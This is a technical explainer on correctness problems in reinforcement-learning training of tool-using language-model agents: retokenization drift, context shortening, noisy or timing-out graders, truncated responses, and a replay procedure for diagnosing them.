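Tool-using systems often pass text rather than token IDs between programs. Suppose the model writes "unlock" as two tokens, un and lock. When the system converts the text back into tokens for the next turn, it may get the single token unlock. The text is the same, but the stored prefix no longer matches the tokens the model wrote.

If the trainer uses the new version, it updates a token the model never chose. The model might have given the two tokens a combined probability of 0.1 and the single token a probability of 0.001. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes the typical symptoms as occasional spikes in the loss and, eventually, an error about mismatched array shapes.

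Chat templates, which turn a list of messages into one string, cause similar problems. LMSYS (2026) describes templates that trim spaces or rewrite tool calls when they reprocess the conversation. Some also delete the model's earlier reasoning when a new message arrives.

These conversions can be deterministic, so repeating them won't reveal a problem. The test is whether the token IDs in each model call's input begin with those of the previous call's input, followed by those of its output.

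The fix is to keep the sampled token IDs and tokenize only the new text that comes from outside the model. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from vLLM, explains that vLLM can now return the token IDs along with the text. Prime Intellect offers a tool that extends a conversation without retokenizing its history.

### Shortened and summarized context

Long runs may exceed the model's context limit, so some systems drop old messages or replace them with a summary. The next state is then a shortened history rather than the old state with the new token and any outside text appended.

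A fixed rule for dropping messages keeps the transitions deterministic but can break the tree property, because two runs that differ only in the dropped text reach the same state. A summary written by a separate model can make the transitions random, because that model may sample a different summary each time. If the trained model writes the summary, the summary's tokens are actions and should stay in the loss.

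A serious error occurs when the trainer computes probabilities from the full transcript instead of the shortened one the agent saw. Suppose an agent needs an order number from a deleted message and guesses the next digit correctly with probability 0.1. With the full transcript, the trainer gives that digit a probability close to 1, so the weight, which is the ratio of the trainer's probability to the agent's, is close to 10. Large gaps between the two probabilities that begin just after a shortening step are a sign of this error.

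The trainer should instead save the exact input to each model call and treat each call as a separate training sample. Every call in a run gets that run's advantage, and the trainer sums the calls' gradients. The group average should count each run once, since a run split into ten samples would otherwise count ten times.

### Graders that change their minds

A noisy grader adds a luck term at the last step. With GRPO, even a rare grading error can have a large effect on the update. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, but the grader times out on one and scores it 0. Without the error, the update for that group would be zero. With it, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the misgraded response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38 each.

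Timeouts can also bias training. If slow but correct programs time out more often, the model learns to avoid them, and the strength of this effect may depend on how busy the grading server was.

The trainer can measure the grader's noise by grading a sample of stored responses twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the grader's variance. If scores are either 0 or 1 and 10% of them change between gradings, the variance is 0.05. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, that is a fifth of the total variance of 0.25. The test should run under normal load, because an idle server may never time out. It won't detect errors that the grader repeats every time.

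Averaging several scores reduces random noise. If the grader times out, the trainer should treat the score as missing and retry the grading. Dropping the responses that timed out would favor those the grader can check quickly.

### Responses that run out of room

A length limit can cut off a correct solution before it reaches the answer. If the trainer scores every cut-off response 0, the model learns to solve problems within the limit, which may not be the goal. Suppose a careful method is right 90% of the time when it finishes, but hits the limit in 40% of attempts. It scores 0.54 on average. A quicker method that always finishes and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, so training favors it.

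Penalizing cut-off responses is correct if the model will have the same length limit in use. If it won't, the trainer can continue a sample of these responses with a higher limit and see how many end up correct. If many do, the simplest fix is to raise the limit. Leaving cut-off responses out of the update also removes the false penalties, but the model can then avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by running over the limit.

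A time limit adds randomness, because the same response may finish on a fast machine but not on a slow one. A fixed token limit doesn't, because the number of tokens left depends only on the length of the prefix.

### A replay procedure

A trainer can look for all of these problems by replaying a few hundred stored runs. This requires saving the exact input and output IDs of each model call, the sampler's log-probabilities, the version of the weights, the tool outputs and the scores. The log-probabilities must come from the distribution the sampler used, after any temperature scaling or removal of unlikely tokens.

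1. **Compare the states.** Check that each call's input begins with the previous input and output, and find the first token that differs. This has to come first, because comparing log-probabilities makes no sense if the tokens are different. A planned shortening of the context is acceptable if the trainer uses the shortened input too.

2. **Compare the log-probabilities.** Feed the stored tokens to the sampler twice, in batches of different sizes, to see whether inference is repeatable. Then feed them to the trainer twice, once with the weights that wrote the response and once with the current weights. For one token, the sampler might have recorded −1.20, and the trainer might give −1.22 with the old weights and −1.35 with the current ones. The engines then account for −0.02 of the gap and the newer weights for −0.13. A few large gaps can hide behind a small average, so the largest gap and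 the effective sample size are also worth recording. SWIFT, a training toolkit, can log such measurements without changing the training.

3. **Compare the rewards.** Grade the stored responses again, several times each, and count timeouts separately from wrong answers. Continue some of the cut-off responses with a higher limit.

4. **Repeat the tool calls.** Restore the environment to its state before each call, make the same call again and count how often the output differs. Calls that send messages or spend money need a test copy of the environment. If 300 repeated calls show no differences, the true rate is probably below 1%. Even a rate of 1% per call would affect about 8% of runs with eight calls.

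Some differences in tool outputs, such as a new timestamp, are harmless. To find out whether a difference matters, the trainer can sample several continuations from each version of the output and compare their average scores.
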